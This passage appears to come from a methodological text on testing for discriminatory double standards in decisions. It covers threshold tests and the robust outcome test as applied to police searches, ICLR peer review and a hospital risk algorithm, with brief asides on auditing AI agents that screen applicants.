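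Officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers at about half the level of risk at which they searched white drivers. The estimated thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers are almost the same, even though the hit rate for Black drivers is 10 points above that for Hispanic drivers and only 3 points below that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test indicates a double standard because their hit rate is 6 points below the white rate. The threshold test does not, since the intervals for the Asian and white thresholds overlap.

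The tests also give different results within departments. In 57 of the 100 departments, the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicated a double standard against Black drivers. In 42 they contradicted each other, and in one they indicated a double standard against white drivers. The threshold test's results were much more uniform. It estimated lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

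### Raleigh

The Raleigh police made the second-most stops. They searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers. The benchmark test therefore indicates a double standard against Black drivers, while the outcome test indicates one against white drivers.

The threshold test agrees with the benchmark test. It estimates a threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The hit rate is higher for Black drivers because of a small high-risk group, which is an example of infra-marginality in real records. The estimated share of drivers with a risk above 20% is four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

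Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test in Raleigh, but two of them are weak. The first is that all three tests indicate a double standard against Hispanic drivers there, which makes the outcome test's result for Black drivers the exception. However, officers may treat Black and Hispanic drivers differently. The second is that substantial bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops, but Raleigh may be unusual.

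The third reason is better because it uses evidence the model did not use. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on suspected contraband that the officer had seen. Such searches succeed 52% of the time, far more often than other searches. If stopped Black drivers more often had contraband in plain view, a larger group of them would indeed have a very high risk of carrying contraband.

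### Varying thresholds and omitted factors

The model has one threshold for each race in each department, but officers differ, and the same officer may be stricter on some days than on others. To check whether this matters, Simoiu and colleagues used the fitted model to generate artificial stops in which the threshold varied at random from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and ran the test on them. The estimated thresholds changed little, and those for Black and Hispanic drivers stayed well below the others. Five points is a large change here, because lowering the threshold for Black drivers by that much in every department would more than triple their search rate.

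Variation in search thresholds is a bigger problem when it is related to race. Suppose officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night. Black drivers would then face a lower threshold on average, even if officers treated everyone the same at any given hour. Simoiu and colleagues therefore ran the test separately for different years, times of day, age groups and sexes. The thresholds varied between subsets, but those for Black and Hispanic drivers were always lower than those for white drivers.

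The law also sets different standards for different searches. Officers normally need probable cause, but a weaker suspicion is enough to check for weapons or to search someone on probation, and officers routinely search people after an arrest. If more Black drivers were on probation, a lower average threshold for them might be lawful. Simoiu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only probable-cause searches, excluding those that seemed to be based on probation. The estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers.

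The gap remained, but its size changed greatly because the white threshold rose by 25 points and the Black threshold by only 1. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the double standard much better than any particular estimate of its size.

As a final check, Simoiu and colleagues reran the test with the day of the week in place of race, and then with the season. It found little difference between the thresholds on Tuesdays and Thursdays, as a sound test should.

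Two explanations other than discrimination remain. Officers may search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, such as carrying cocaine instead of marijuana, and they may suspect Black and Hispanic drivers of such crimes more often. The records don't include the suspected offence. Search policies may also differ within a department. An extra search may take less time in a heavily policed neighbourhood, for example, which could justify a lower threshold there. Canay and colleagues made the same objection to marginal outcome tests.

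### A faster version, and wider use

Fitting the original model can take hours, and running all the checks for a careful analysis requires dozens of fits. Pierson and colleagues made the test much faster by replacing the beta distribution with what they call a discriminant distribution, which is easier to compute.

They suppose that an officer sees a single level of suspicion, $x$. Among innocent people, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0. Among guilty people, it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on $\delta$. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of guilt at suspicion level $x$. If a share $\phi$ of people are guilty, the odds of guilt at that level are

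$$\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\; e^{\delta x - \delta^2/2}$$

The discriminant distribution describes how $g(x)$ varies over everyone whom the police stop. Its second parameter, $\delta$, measures how well officers can tell the guilty from the innocent. A threshold on risk corresponds to a cut-off $x^*$ on suspicion, so the search rate is just the part of the two bell curves beyond that cut-off:

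$$s = (1-\phi)\,\bar\Phi(x^*) + \phi\,\bar\Phi(x^* - \delta)$$

$\bar\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve above a given point. The first term counts the innocent people officers search and the second counts the guilty people they search, so the hit rate is the second term divided by the sum of the two.

Pierson and colleagues applied both versions to 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012 to study whom officers frisked for weapons. The fitting time fell from 5,977 seconds to 42 seconds. The estimated thresholds for Black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower than those for white pedestrians in the same precinct.

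They also extended the test to the decision to stop someone, even though there are no records of the people officers did not stop. The extension assumes that officers are equally likely to encounter any resident of a precinct and takes the racial mix of residents from the census. On about 723,000 stops for suspected possession of a weapon, the estimated threshold was about 6% for white pedestrians, 1% for Black pedestrians and 2% for Hispanic pedestrians. These figures hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the assumed white share of people on the street. An auditor could use the same approach for an AI agent that looks for job candidates and logs only the ones it contacts, if the make-up of the whole pool is known.

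*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) compiled a national dataset of more than 60 million stops by state patrols, and the records from nine states were detailed enough for the threshold test. Searches succeeded 28% of the time for both white and Black drivers and 22% of the time for Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test indicated a double standard only against Hispanic drivers. The estimated thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, which indicates a double standard against both minority groups. As in Raleigh, the difference between the tests seems to come from a small number of Black drivers with a high estimated risk. After Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana, searches of all groups fell sharply, but the thresholds for minority drivers were still lower than those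 for white drivers.

### How much the assumptions decide

The main criticism of the threshold test now comes from one of its inventors. Gaebler and Goel write that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify the estimates. The first paper on the test already acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote: without the equations that link the departments, the priors would determine the estimates instead of the data.

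Assuming that risks follow a beta distribution doesn't settle the question, since they do in both imaginary departments. The test relies mostly on the assumption that racial groups differ in the same way in every department. There are reasons to doubt that assumption. For example, if innocent minority drivers look nervous because they expect unfair treatment, the effect is presumably stronger where people trust the police less, so the groups' risk distributions could differ more in some towns than in others.

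The model requires the contrast between Black and white drivers to be the same in Raleigh as everywhere else in the state. The conclusion that Raleigh's officers have a lower threshold for Black drivers therefore depends partly on records from 99 other departments.

The paper's checks address this criticism only in part. The fitted model reproduces the observed search rates with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates with one of 2.9 points. This is some evidence for the linking equations, because they could easily have failed to fit 400 hit rates. But a different model might fit just as well and yield other thresholds. The check with varying thresholds can't rule this out, because its artificial drivers come from the same fitted beta distributions. The check with days of the week can't rule it out either, because drivers stopped on Tuesdays and Thursdays probably have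 similar risk distributions, and the hard case is two groups whose distributions differ.

The New York study used discriminant distributions instead of beta distributions, and its thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the beta version. Pierson and colleagues rightly treat this as a check on robustness, but it is a limited one because discriminant distributions can approximate many beta distributions fairly closely and both versions link locations in the same way.

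The two simple tests also support the threshold test's statewide finding for North Carolina, because officers there searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers and found contraband less often. In Raleigh, the simple tests give conflicting results for Black drivers, so an auditor who rejects the model's assumptions has much less reason to accept the threshold test's result.

### Other repairs from policing research

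Other researchers have tried to deal with infra-marginality by making different assumptions. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) uses an equilibrium model in which average hit rates can serve as thresholds. Police in Maryland were much more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers, but the hit rates for the two groups were about equal. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the searches were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers.

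That conclusion is fragile. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross (2003) allowed for the fact that police often don't see potential offenders at all, and distinguished two levels of offence severity. The Maryland data were then consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the other direction, depending on which equilibrium held. In *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, Persico and Todd defended the approach by showing that it can still work when officers and drivers vary, although it still requires drivers to adjust their behaviour to the risk of a search.

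Anwar and Fang (2006) compared groups of officers instead. If no officers are prejudiced, whichever group searches white drivers more often should also search Black drivers more often, and the groups' ranking by hit rate should also be the same for both races of driver. If white officers search Black drivers more often than Black officers do, but white drivers less often, at least one group must have a double standard. The comparison can't identify which group, and as Simoiu and colleagues point out, it can't detect prejudice that all officers share.

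Feigenberg and Miller (2021) measured the results of marginal searches in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, the Texas study in which troopers seemed to search almost at random. They used about 5 million speeding stops and compared troopers who worked in the same area at the same times, assuming that chance determined which of them stopped a given driver. Some troopers searched far more often than others. If troopers had worked down from the most suspicious drivers to less suspicious ones, those who searched most often should have had lower hit rates.

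Each additional 100 searches of white drivers produced about 38 finds, whether a trooper searched rarely or often. The figure was 35 for Black drivers and 30 for Hispanic drivers. These marginal rates were close to the average hit rates, so infra-marginality was not a problem in these data. This conclusion assumes that troopers who search more are not also better at choosing whom to search, and Feigenberg and Miller found several signs that they were not. For example, troopers with high and low search rates searched drivers with similar recorded characteristics.

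In Texas, the marginal search was about as successful as the average one, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold test. The test uses a smooth risk distribution, in which drivers right at the threshold are always less risky than the average searched driver, so the estimated threshold must be lower than the hit rate. Texas was one of the nine states in the national analysis, and if its troopers could not rank the drivers they searched by risk, the model may have put their thresholds too low.

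Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, drops both the beta distribution and the fixed threshold. An officer may search some drivers at a given level of risk and not others, as long as the probability of a search does not fall as risk rises. Shea compares each officer's searches across three weekday shifts and the same three shifts at weekends. The mix of drivers may change between these six settings, but Shea assumes that the officer's standard stays the same. Shea then checks whether any single standard, applied to white and minority drivers alike, could have produced all of the officer's search and hit rates, and infers a double standard if none could.

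Shea applied this test to the 50 officers in Nashville who had made the most searches. Six failed at least one of two versions of the test, and each version had four failures. That is not many more than chance would produce, since with a 5% error rate, about two or three of 50 fair officers would fail each version. Some individual cases still stand out, such as an officer who searched 4.0% of white drivers and 12.8% of minority drivers without ever finding anything.

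For officers who fail, the method gives a range for the size of the double standard instead of a single estimate. Some ranges are wide, and the direction of the bias can remain uncertain. Shea also had to assume fewer drivers at each higher level of risk, so the method still restricts the shape of the distribution, though much less than the threshold test does. Its wider ranges better reflect how little an auditor can learn about a single officer's threshold from search and hit rates when assuming less about the drivers.

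## Police searches in California and peer review at ICLR: the robust outcome test

Shea's test assumes less than the threshold test, but it needs records of the same officer in several settings. The robust outcome test, which Gaebler and Goel proposed in 2025, needs only the decision rate and the outcome rate for each of two groups, and these four numbers can all come from a single decision-maker. The test indicates a double standard against a group of loan applicants if the bank approves them less often than other applicants and the ones it approves repay more often. For searches, it indicates a double standard against a group if officers search that group more often and find contraband less often. If the two comparisons indicate double standards against different groups, the result is inconclusive.

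Researchers had often published both rates without combining them. Gaebler and Goel proved that, although each test is unreliable alone, the two are reliable when they agree, provided the groups' risk distributions meet one condition.

### The theorem

The condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let $f_1(r)$ and $f_0(r)$ be the heights of two groups' risk distributions at risk $r$. The property holds if the ratio

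$$\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)}$$

only rises, or only falls, as $r$ increases. This is the same as requiring one group's share of people to change steadily with risk. Suppose group 1 makes up 40% of the loan applicants who are 30% likely to repay, 30% of those who are 50% likely to, and 15% of those who are 80% likely to. The share falls all the way, as the property requires. If it fell from 40% to 15% and then rose to 40% again, the property would fail, because group 1 would be over-represented among both the weakest and the strongest applicants.

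Let $G$ be an applicant's group and let $D$ be 1 for applicants who get a loan. As before, $Y$ is 1 for those who repay. Suppose the property holds, both groups have members at every level of risk, and the bank lends to at least some of group 1. The theorem states that if group 1 has a lower decision rate,

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=1) < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=0)$$

and a higher outcome rate,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=1) > \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=0)$$

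then group 1 faces a higher threshold:

$$t_1 > t_0$$

Both comparisons use raw rates. The auditor doesn't adjust for income or credit scores, so a missing variable cannot distort the adjustment.

### Why one of the two tests must be right

Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, derive the theorem from two consequences of the property. Both involve a group's base rate, which is the share of all its members who would repay if everyone got a loan. Suppose group A has a higher base rate than group B. Then at any threshold that applies to both groups:

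- at least as large a share of group A clears the threshold
- group A's successful applicants repay at least as often.

If the bank doesn't hold group A to a higher threshold than group B, group A's approval rate is at least as high as group B's, because lowering group A's threshold can only raise its approval rate. So if the benchmark test indicates a double standard against group A, there is one.

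The outcome test is the reliable one for group B. Group B's borrowers can repay more often than group A's only if the bank holds group B to a higher threshold, because a lower threshold would add riskier borrowers. So if the outcome test indicates a double standard against group B, that result is correct too.

The auditor usually doesn't know which group has the higher base rate, and so doesn't know which test to trust. When both tests indicate a double standard against the same group, the auditor doesn't need to know, because one of the two tests is reliable whichever group has the higher base rate.

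The decision-maker doesn't need a sharp cut-off. In a more general version of the theorem, the probability of approval can rise gradually with risk, for example along the curve

$$d_g(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t_g - r)}}$$

Here $t_g$ is the risk at which an applicant from group $g$ has an even chance of approval, and $k$ measures how sharply approval depends on risk. The theorem still holds if $k$ is the same for both groups, so it could apply to the weaker language models that Smolin and Wilder studied, whose likelihood of acting rose gradually with belief. The general version also allows outcomes measured in money, such as the amount repaid.

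The robust outcome test can indicate that group 1 never gets the decision more often than group 0 at the same risk, and gets it less often at some levels of risk, but it doesn't show why. For example, Canay and colleagues' judge accepts more risk from defendants with jobs. If jobs are more common among white defendants, the test can find a double standard.

### When both groups are equally hard to judge

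Gaebler and Goel expect the property to hold when decision-makers find it about equally hard to judge members of both groups, so that the two groups' risks are about equally spread out. Two bell curves have the property exactly when they are equally wide. Two different beta distributions, the kind used in the original threshold test, have it exactly when their curves cross once, which equal concentration guarantees.

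The test can fail if one group is much easier to judge. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel, a bank applies a 50% threshold to everybody. It approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and the first group's borrowers repay more often (67% against 62%). The robust outcome test wrongly indicates a double standard against the first group, whose risks are more spread out. The second imaginary police department in the previous section is another example.

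Gaebler and Goel describe their assumptions as substantially weaker than those of the threshold test. In most respects they are, since they don't require a particular family of curves or any link between departments. But they largely rule out one group's risks being more spread out than another's, which the threshold test allows.

An AI agent could violate the condition if its files contain more information about one group. For example, applicants with short credit histories may nearly all look like medium risks, while long histories let the agent pick out both very safe and very risky applicants. Discrimination can also make the spread of estimated risk differ between groups. Gaebler and Goel give the example of redlining, in which lenders ignored important signs of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to minorities. They suggest that a violation of the condition should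 lead people to ask whether decision-makers are deliberately ignoring useful information.

They checked the property in four sets of records, which Gaebler and Goel describe in detail:

| Decision | Outcome | People whose risk they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | Default | About 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform in August 2021 |
| Bail | New arrest within two years | About 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida |
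| Police search | Possession of a weapon | About 1.1 million pedestrians stopped in New York City in 2011 and 2012 |
| Law school admission | Passing the bar exam | About 23,000 students who started law school in 1991 |

In each case, they used a statistical model to estimate everyone's risk, sorted people into ten bands from lowest to highest, and looked at how one group's share changed from band to band. They compared Black people with white people and Hispanic people with white people. In all eight comparisons, the share rose or fell fairly steadily.

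This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The property concerns risk as the decision-maker could judge it, but the models estimated risk only from what was in the records. If New York officers could read one group's behaviour better than another's, the records would not show it, and the estimated distributions would look more alike than the real ones. Selective labels are also a problem, and not only in the lending data. The law school records, for example, cover only applicants who enrolled.

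Because the property held only approximately, Gaebler and Goel used simulations to check how much the departures mattered. They took the estimated risk distributions from the four datasets, tried thresholds at every percentile for each group, and calculated the decision and outcome rates that each pair would produce. They had set the thresholds, so they knew the right answer. When the robust outcome test found a double standard, it almost always identified the disadvantaged group correctly. When the thresholds were equal, the test was almost always inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test often found a double standard where there was none, or found one against the group that the thresholds favoured.

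The results were similar when decisions depended only gradually on risk. The test can therefore tolerate violations like those in the four datasets, but the simulations cannot show how large the violations are elsewhere.

The robust outcome test is often inconclusive when base rates differ widely. Suppose a bank raises its threshold for the group with the lower base rate. That group's repayment rate starts out lower, so it must rise past the other group's before the test can detect the double standard. If the bank raises its threshold for the group with the higher base rate, that group's approval rate must first fall below the other's. In both cases, a modest double standard goes undetected. The problem was greatest in the law school data, where the groups' bar passage rates are far apart.

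### Searches by 56 California agencies

California requires police to record whom they stop, why, and what happens next. The requirement first applied to every agency in the state in 2022, when 536 agencies recorded more than 4.5 million stops. Gaebler and Goel excluded stops that officers made because they knew of a warrant, probation or parole, which partly removes one of the lawful explanations that complicated the North Carolina results. They also excluded consensual encounters and stops in schools. They then kept only the agencies that had stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people, which left about 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

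The robust outcome test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 of the 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, so hardly any agency showed the opposite pattern.

The ordinary outcome test gives a different result. In about a third of the California agencies, searches of Black people found contraband more often than searches of white people, which would indicate discrimination against white people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research on police searches, but some of that research relied on the same simple tests, which limits the force of their argument. A stronger reason to doubt the result is that infra-marginality could produce it. Most of these agencies also searched Black people more often, and a single threshold would lead to both differences if the Black people they stopped were more likely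 to have contraband. There could also be a double standard against Black people that is too small for the test to detect.

Base rates in such data depend partly on whom the police stop. Among pedestrians stopped in New York, white people had the higher base rate, which Gaebler and Goel think is probably due to discrimination in deciding whom to stop. In California, where most stops were of vehicles, white people probably had the lower base rate. The test covers only people who were stopped, so it can't detect discrimination in the choice of whom to stop. For the same reason, a test of an AI agent's shortlist would miss discrimination by a filter that removed people before they reached the agent.

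Gaebler and Goel could not check the monotone likelihood ratio property in the California data. Officers there record many details only when they search someone, so the data contain too little information to estimate the risk of everyone stopped. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the California data resemble the New York data, where the property held approximately.

The analysis also treats the observed rates as exact. If an agency stopped 1,000 Black people and searched 5% of them, its hit rate would come from only 50 searches, and chance could easily determine the result. For such cases, Gaebler and Goel describe a stricter version of the test that requires both differences to be statistically significant. But chance does not explain the statewide pattern well. If search rates and hit rates differed only by chance, the test would indicate discrimination against Black people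 in about 14 of the 56 agencies and against white people in about as many.

*Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* supports the California result with another method. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel examined about 1.5 million stops from the same year and used the recorded details to estimate each person's probability of carrying contraband. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a similar estimated risk. The researchers also found that officers could have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities by searching only people above a given level of estimated risk.

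Grossman and colleagues did not need to assume the monotone likelihood ratio property, but their method relies on the recorded details to capture what officers knew, a weakness the robust outcome test avoids. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone, although they draw on the same state's records and share an author.

### What the test leaves open

An inconclusive result doesn't establish equal treatment, because the thresholds may differ by too little for the test to detect. Gaebler and Goel note that the two simple tests give conflicting results in Pope and Sydnor's study of the lending website Prosper, and they advise caution about the study's conclusion that there was discrimination. Many other older studies reported outcome rates without decision rates, so readers can't apply the robust outcome test to them.

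The test also doesn't measure the size of a double standard. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps in the two rates indicate more discrimination, but proving this would probably require further assumptions about the risk distributions. A regulator could use the test to show that an AI agent holds women to a higher standard, but not whether the difference is 2 percentage points or 20.

Finally, the recorded outcomes must be unbiased. Police records of contraband are probably accurate enough, but many outcomes in hiring are less reliable. Suppose an employer uses managers' ratings to judge the people its AI agent selected, and the managers underrate women. The women will seem less successful than they are, which could hide the fact that the agent held them to a higher threshold. If the managers overrated women, the test could indicate a double standard that doesn't exist.

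### Borderline papers at a machine-learning conference

Peer review can avoid much of the selective labels problem, because a rejected paper often appears elsewhere. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studies the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviews and decisions even for rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair makes the final decision. The process is double-blind, so reviewers aren't told who wrote the paper.

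The researchers restricted their analysis to papers near the cut-off. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they found the average reviewer score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance, and kept the papers within half a standard deviation of that score. This left 10,416 borderline papers, of which the conference accepted 4,922 and rejected 5,494.

The restriction reduces infra-marginality by leaving out outstanding papers that any chair would accept. It doesn't remove it, because acceptance rates still ranged from about 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top. The band is also based on reviewers' scores, whereas the chair can read the paper, the full reviews and the authors' replies, so a paper close to the cut-off by its scores may be far from it in the chair's judgement.

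Ibrahim and colleagues compared papers by institutional prestige, country and gender, and their main finding concerns prestige. They split the data into two halves and compared papers with the same reviewer scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower than other papers in one half and 1.6 points lower in the other.

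They attribute the gap to the chairs' decisions, because the difference in reviewers' scores was not statistically significant. This conclusion seems too strong, because acceptance rises so steeply with the score in this band that even a tiny difference in scores matters. Before the adjustment for scores, the gaps were 1.7 and 3.2 points, so the scores account for at least half of the gap in each half of the data.

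The evidence for a gap at equal scores is also weaker than it first appears. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times. Chance alone produced gaps as large as the real ones in 67% of shuffles for one half of the data and 20% for the other. The gap also depends on how prestige is defined, and it nearly vanished when they compared the top 10 institutions with all others.

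The best evidence comes from ICLR 2026, whose papers the researchers had not examined when they registered their plan. The gap among its 5,486 borderline papers was 2.8 points, and only about 3% of shuffles produced a gap that large.

### Following accepted and rejected papers

If chairs set a higher bar for papers from less prestigious institutions, the ones they accept should do better afterwards than other accepted papers with the same scores. The rejected ones should do better too, because a stricter cut-off turns away papers that would otherwise have been accepted. In terms of the model, both of these averages rise when the threshold $t$ rises:

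$$E[R \mid R \ge t] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[R \mid R < t]$$

In the simple threshold model, the theorem also covers the comparison of rejected papers, although Ibrahim and colleagues call this comparison an extension that the theorem doesn't cover. The same proof applies with rejection as the decision and failure as the outcome, because reversing the scale of risk doesn't affect the monotone likelihood ratio property. The study does depart from the theorem by adjusting acceptance rates for reviewer scores, whereas the theorem uses raw rates, and by relying on indirect measures of a paper's quality.

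The researchers used four outcomes for all papers: citations, a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work, and two measures of novelty. For rejected papers, they added the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published the paper. With three group comparisons, this made 27 tests. They decided in advance that only citations and the standing of the eventual venue could establish a double standard, because the other measures are more disputed.

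None of the 27 tests confirmed the gap in acceptance rates. The table gives the main results, with citation differences in standard deviations:

| Papers compared with the rest | Acceptance at equal scores | Citations if accepted | Citations if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author from a top-25 institution | 0.9 points lower | 0.07 lower | 0.10 lower |
| From outside Western, rich, democratic countries | 0.4 points higher | 0.05 higher | no reliable estimate |
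| At least one author with a typically female name | direction differs between halves of the data | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate |

For prestige, the benchmark test indicates a higher bar for authors outside the top institutions, while the outcome test indicates the opposite, so the robust outcome test is inconclusive. An auditor who looked only at citations might have concluded that chairs were biased against the top institutions.

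The comparison by country shows that the ordinary outcome test can also make the opposite error. Accepted papers from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries received more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores. The test would indicate that they faced a higher bar, but chairs had accepted papers from these countries slightly more often.

The gender results are too uncertain to support a conclusion. Overall, ten of the 27 tests gave no reliable estimate of uncertainty, so the absence of a confirming result is based on only 17 tests.

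Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, because well-known institutions attract attention to their papers. If equally good papers from other institutions get fewer citations, this could hide a higher bar for them. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely the authors had been cited before, but acknowledge that a higher bar could still be hidden. This biased-outcome problem is the main reason not to read the result as evidence of equal standards.

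The researchers could trace only about 70% of the rejected papers to a later record, and in 2025 they traced more of those from top institutions (70%) than of the others (60%). Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing papers, the citation difference for rejected papers could be anywhere from 0.42 standard deviations lower to 0.30 higher. Authors also revise papers after a rejection, so later success may reflect the revision instead of the version the chair saw. Adjusting for the extent of revision barely changed the results.

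The study's check of the monotone likelihood ratio property provides little reassurance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that reviewers' scores within the band varied by almost the same amount for papers with and without an author from a top institution. But the band is too narrow for the variation to differ much between the two groups. The property also concerns the chairs' own estimates of quality, which nobody recorded.

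Despite these problems, having outcomes for rejected papers is an advantage. An employer that uses an AI agent to screen applicants could similarly try to follow the later careers of people the agent rejected. It would face the same difficulties, because some people are harder to trace and a rejection can itself affect a career.

### Why accurate use of prestige escapes the test

The gap in acceptance rates was concentrated among papers that their authors had posted online before the decision, where a chair could have learned who wrote them. Among these, papers without an author from a top institution were accepted 3.4 percentage points less often than others with equal scores. Among the rest, the difference was 0.2 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chairs may have used prestige to predict quality. They note that the pattern doesn't prove this, because authors choose whether to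 post a paper and a chair may never have seen the online version.

If chairs did use prestige, and used it accurately, we would not expect the robust outcome test to detect it. Suppose a chair accepts papers that are at least 50% likely to prove influential. Among papers with a certain set of reviews, 55% of those from top institutions and 45% of the others prove influential. A chair who knows this and has no other information will accept the papers from top institutions and reject the others. A paper from a less prestigious institution needs further evidence, such as a convincing reply to the reviewers, to raise its probability to 50%. Papers at that threshold are equally likely to prove influential, whichever kind of institution they come from.

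Papers at the margin therefore do equally well, whatever institution they come from. This is accurate statistical discrimination, so there is no double standard.

A chair who exaggerated the value of prestige, however, would underestimate papers from other institutions and in effect hold them to a higher threshold, like the bank with the faulty score. At the margin, these papers would do better than papers from top institutions, and an outcome test could in principle detect the difference.

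Double-blind review at ICLR is meant to keep authors' identities out of the decision, so using them is unacceptable even if they predict quality accurately. To find out whether a chair or an AI agent uses such information at all, an auditor needs an experiment that changes only that information. A paired test does this by submitting applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name.

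## When scores and cut-offs are recorded: a hospital algorithm and an AI loan agent's log

Police officers and conference chairs don't write down how risky a driver looks or how good a paper seems, so an auditor has to infer their thresholds from decisions and outcomes. Scoring software records a number for every person, and the organisation that uses it usually sets a formal cut-off. A cut-off that is the same for everybody still needs testing, because the same score can mean different things for different groups, and the cut-off then holds those groups to different standards.

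### A hospital's cut-off

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if the software scored them above the 97th percentile. If their score was above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. The software did not use race, and both cut-offs applied to everyone.

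At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same cut-off. Patients benefit from a place in the programme, so the higher threshold put Black patients at a disadvantage.

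The cause was that the developers had trained the software to predict medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less because they face more obstacles to getting care and trust the health system less.

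An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Makers of such software often used cost as the outcome, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Health is still the better outcome for an audit, because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. The choice between early default and long-run profit mattered in the same way for the British lender.

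The two simple tests would not have detected this double standard. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. About 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients were above the cut-off, so the benchmark test would have indicated a lower bar for Black patients. Given that result, the robust outcome test could not have produced a finding against the software, whatever the outcome rates were.

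To estimate the effect of the double standard, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software probably couldn't reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the top group selected by a model that predicted costs was 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for a model that predicted chronic conditions.

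The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Training the software on a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. At an employer or bank, a person who approves an AI agent's recommendations may likewise fail to remove a double standard from them.

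### What a single cut-off means in true risk

Let $S$ be the score and $s^*$ the cut-off. If risk rises with the score, the threshold that the software applies to group $g$ is the true risk of that group's members at the cut-off:

$$t_g = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s^*, G = g)$$

For the hospital, the average number of chronic conditions replaces the probability. A score is calibrated for a group if it matches the group's actual outcomes, so that 70% of applicants who score 70% repay. For the bank with the faulty score, $s^*$ was 50% for everyone, but $t_g$ was 60% for the group whose chances of repaying were understated by the score. Gaebler and Goel note that this can happen when a factor such as income predicts repayment differently in different groups and the score doesn't account for the difference.

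Comparing people at the same score, such as the cut-off, also avoids infra-marginality, because the distribution of other scores doesn't affect the comparison. In practice, an auditor has to include people across a narrow band of scores to get a large enough sample, so a smaller version of the problem can return if one group's scores are higher within the band.

The hospital's records also let the researchers measure health on both sides of the cut-off, because patients who missed out on the programme still visited doctors. A lender, by contrast, can observe repayment only from applicants it approves.

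A score can be calibrated and still be unfair. Suppose half of a group's applicants are 90% likely to repay and the other half are 50% likely to. A lender that ignores everything distinguishing the two halves gives everyone a score of 70%, which is correct on average. With a cut-off of 75%, it rejects them all, including the half who are 90% likely to repay. Redlining worked similarly. To detect this kind of unfairness, an auditor has to estimate risk using information the lender ignored.

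### Adjusting for risk instead of for everything

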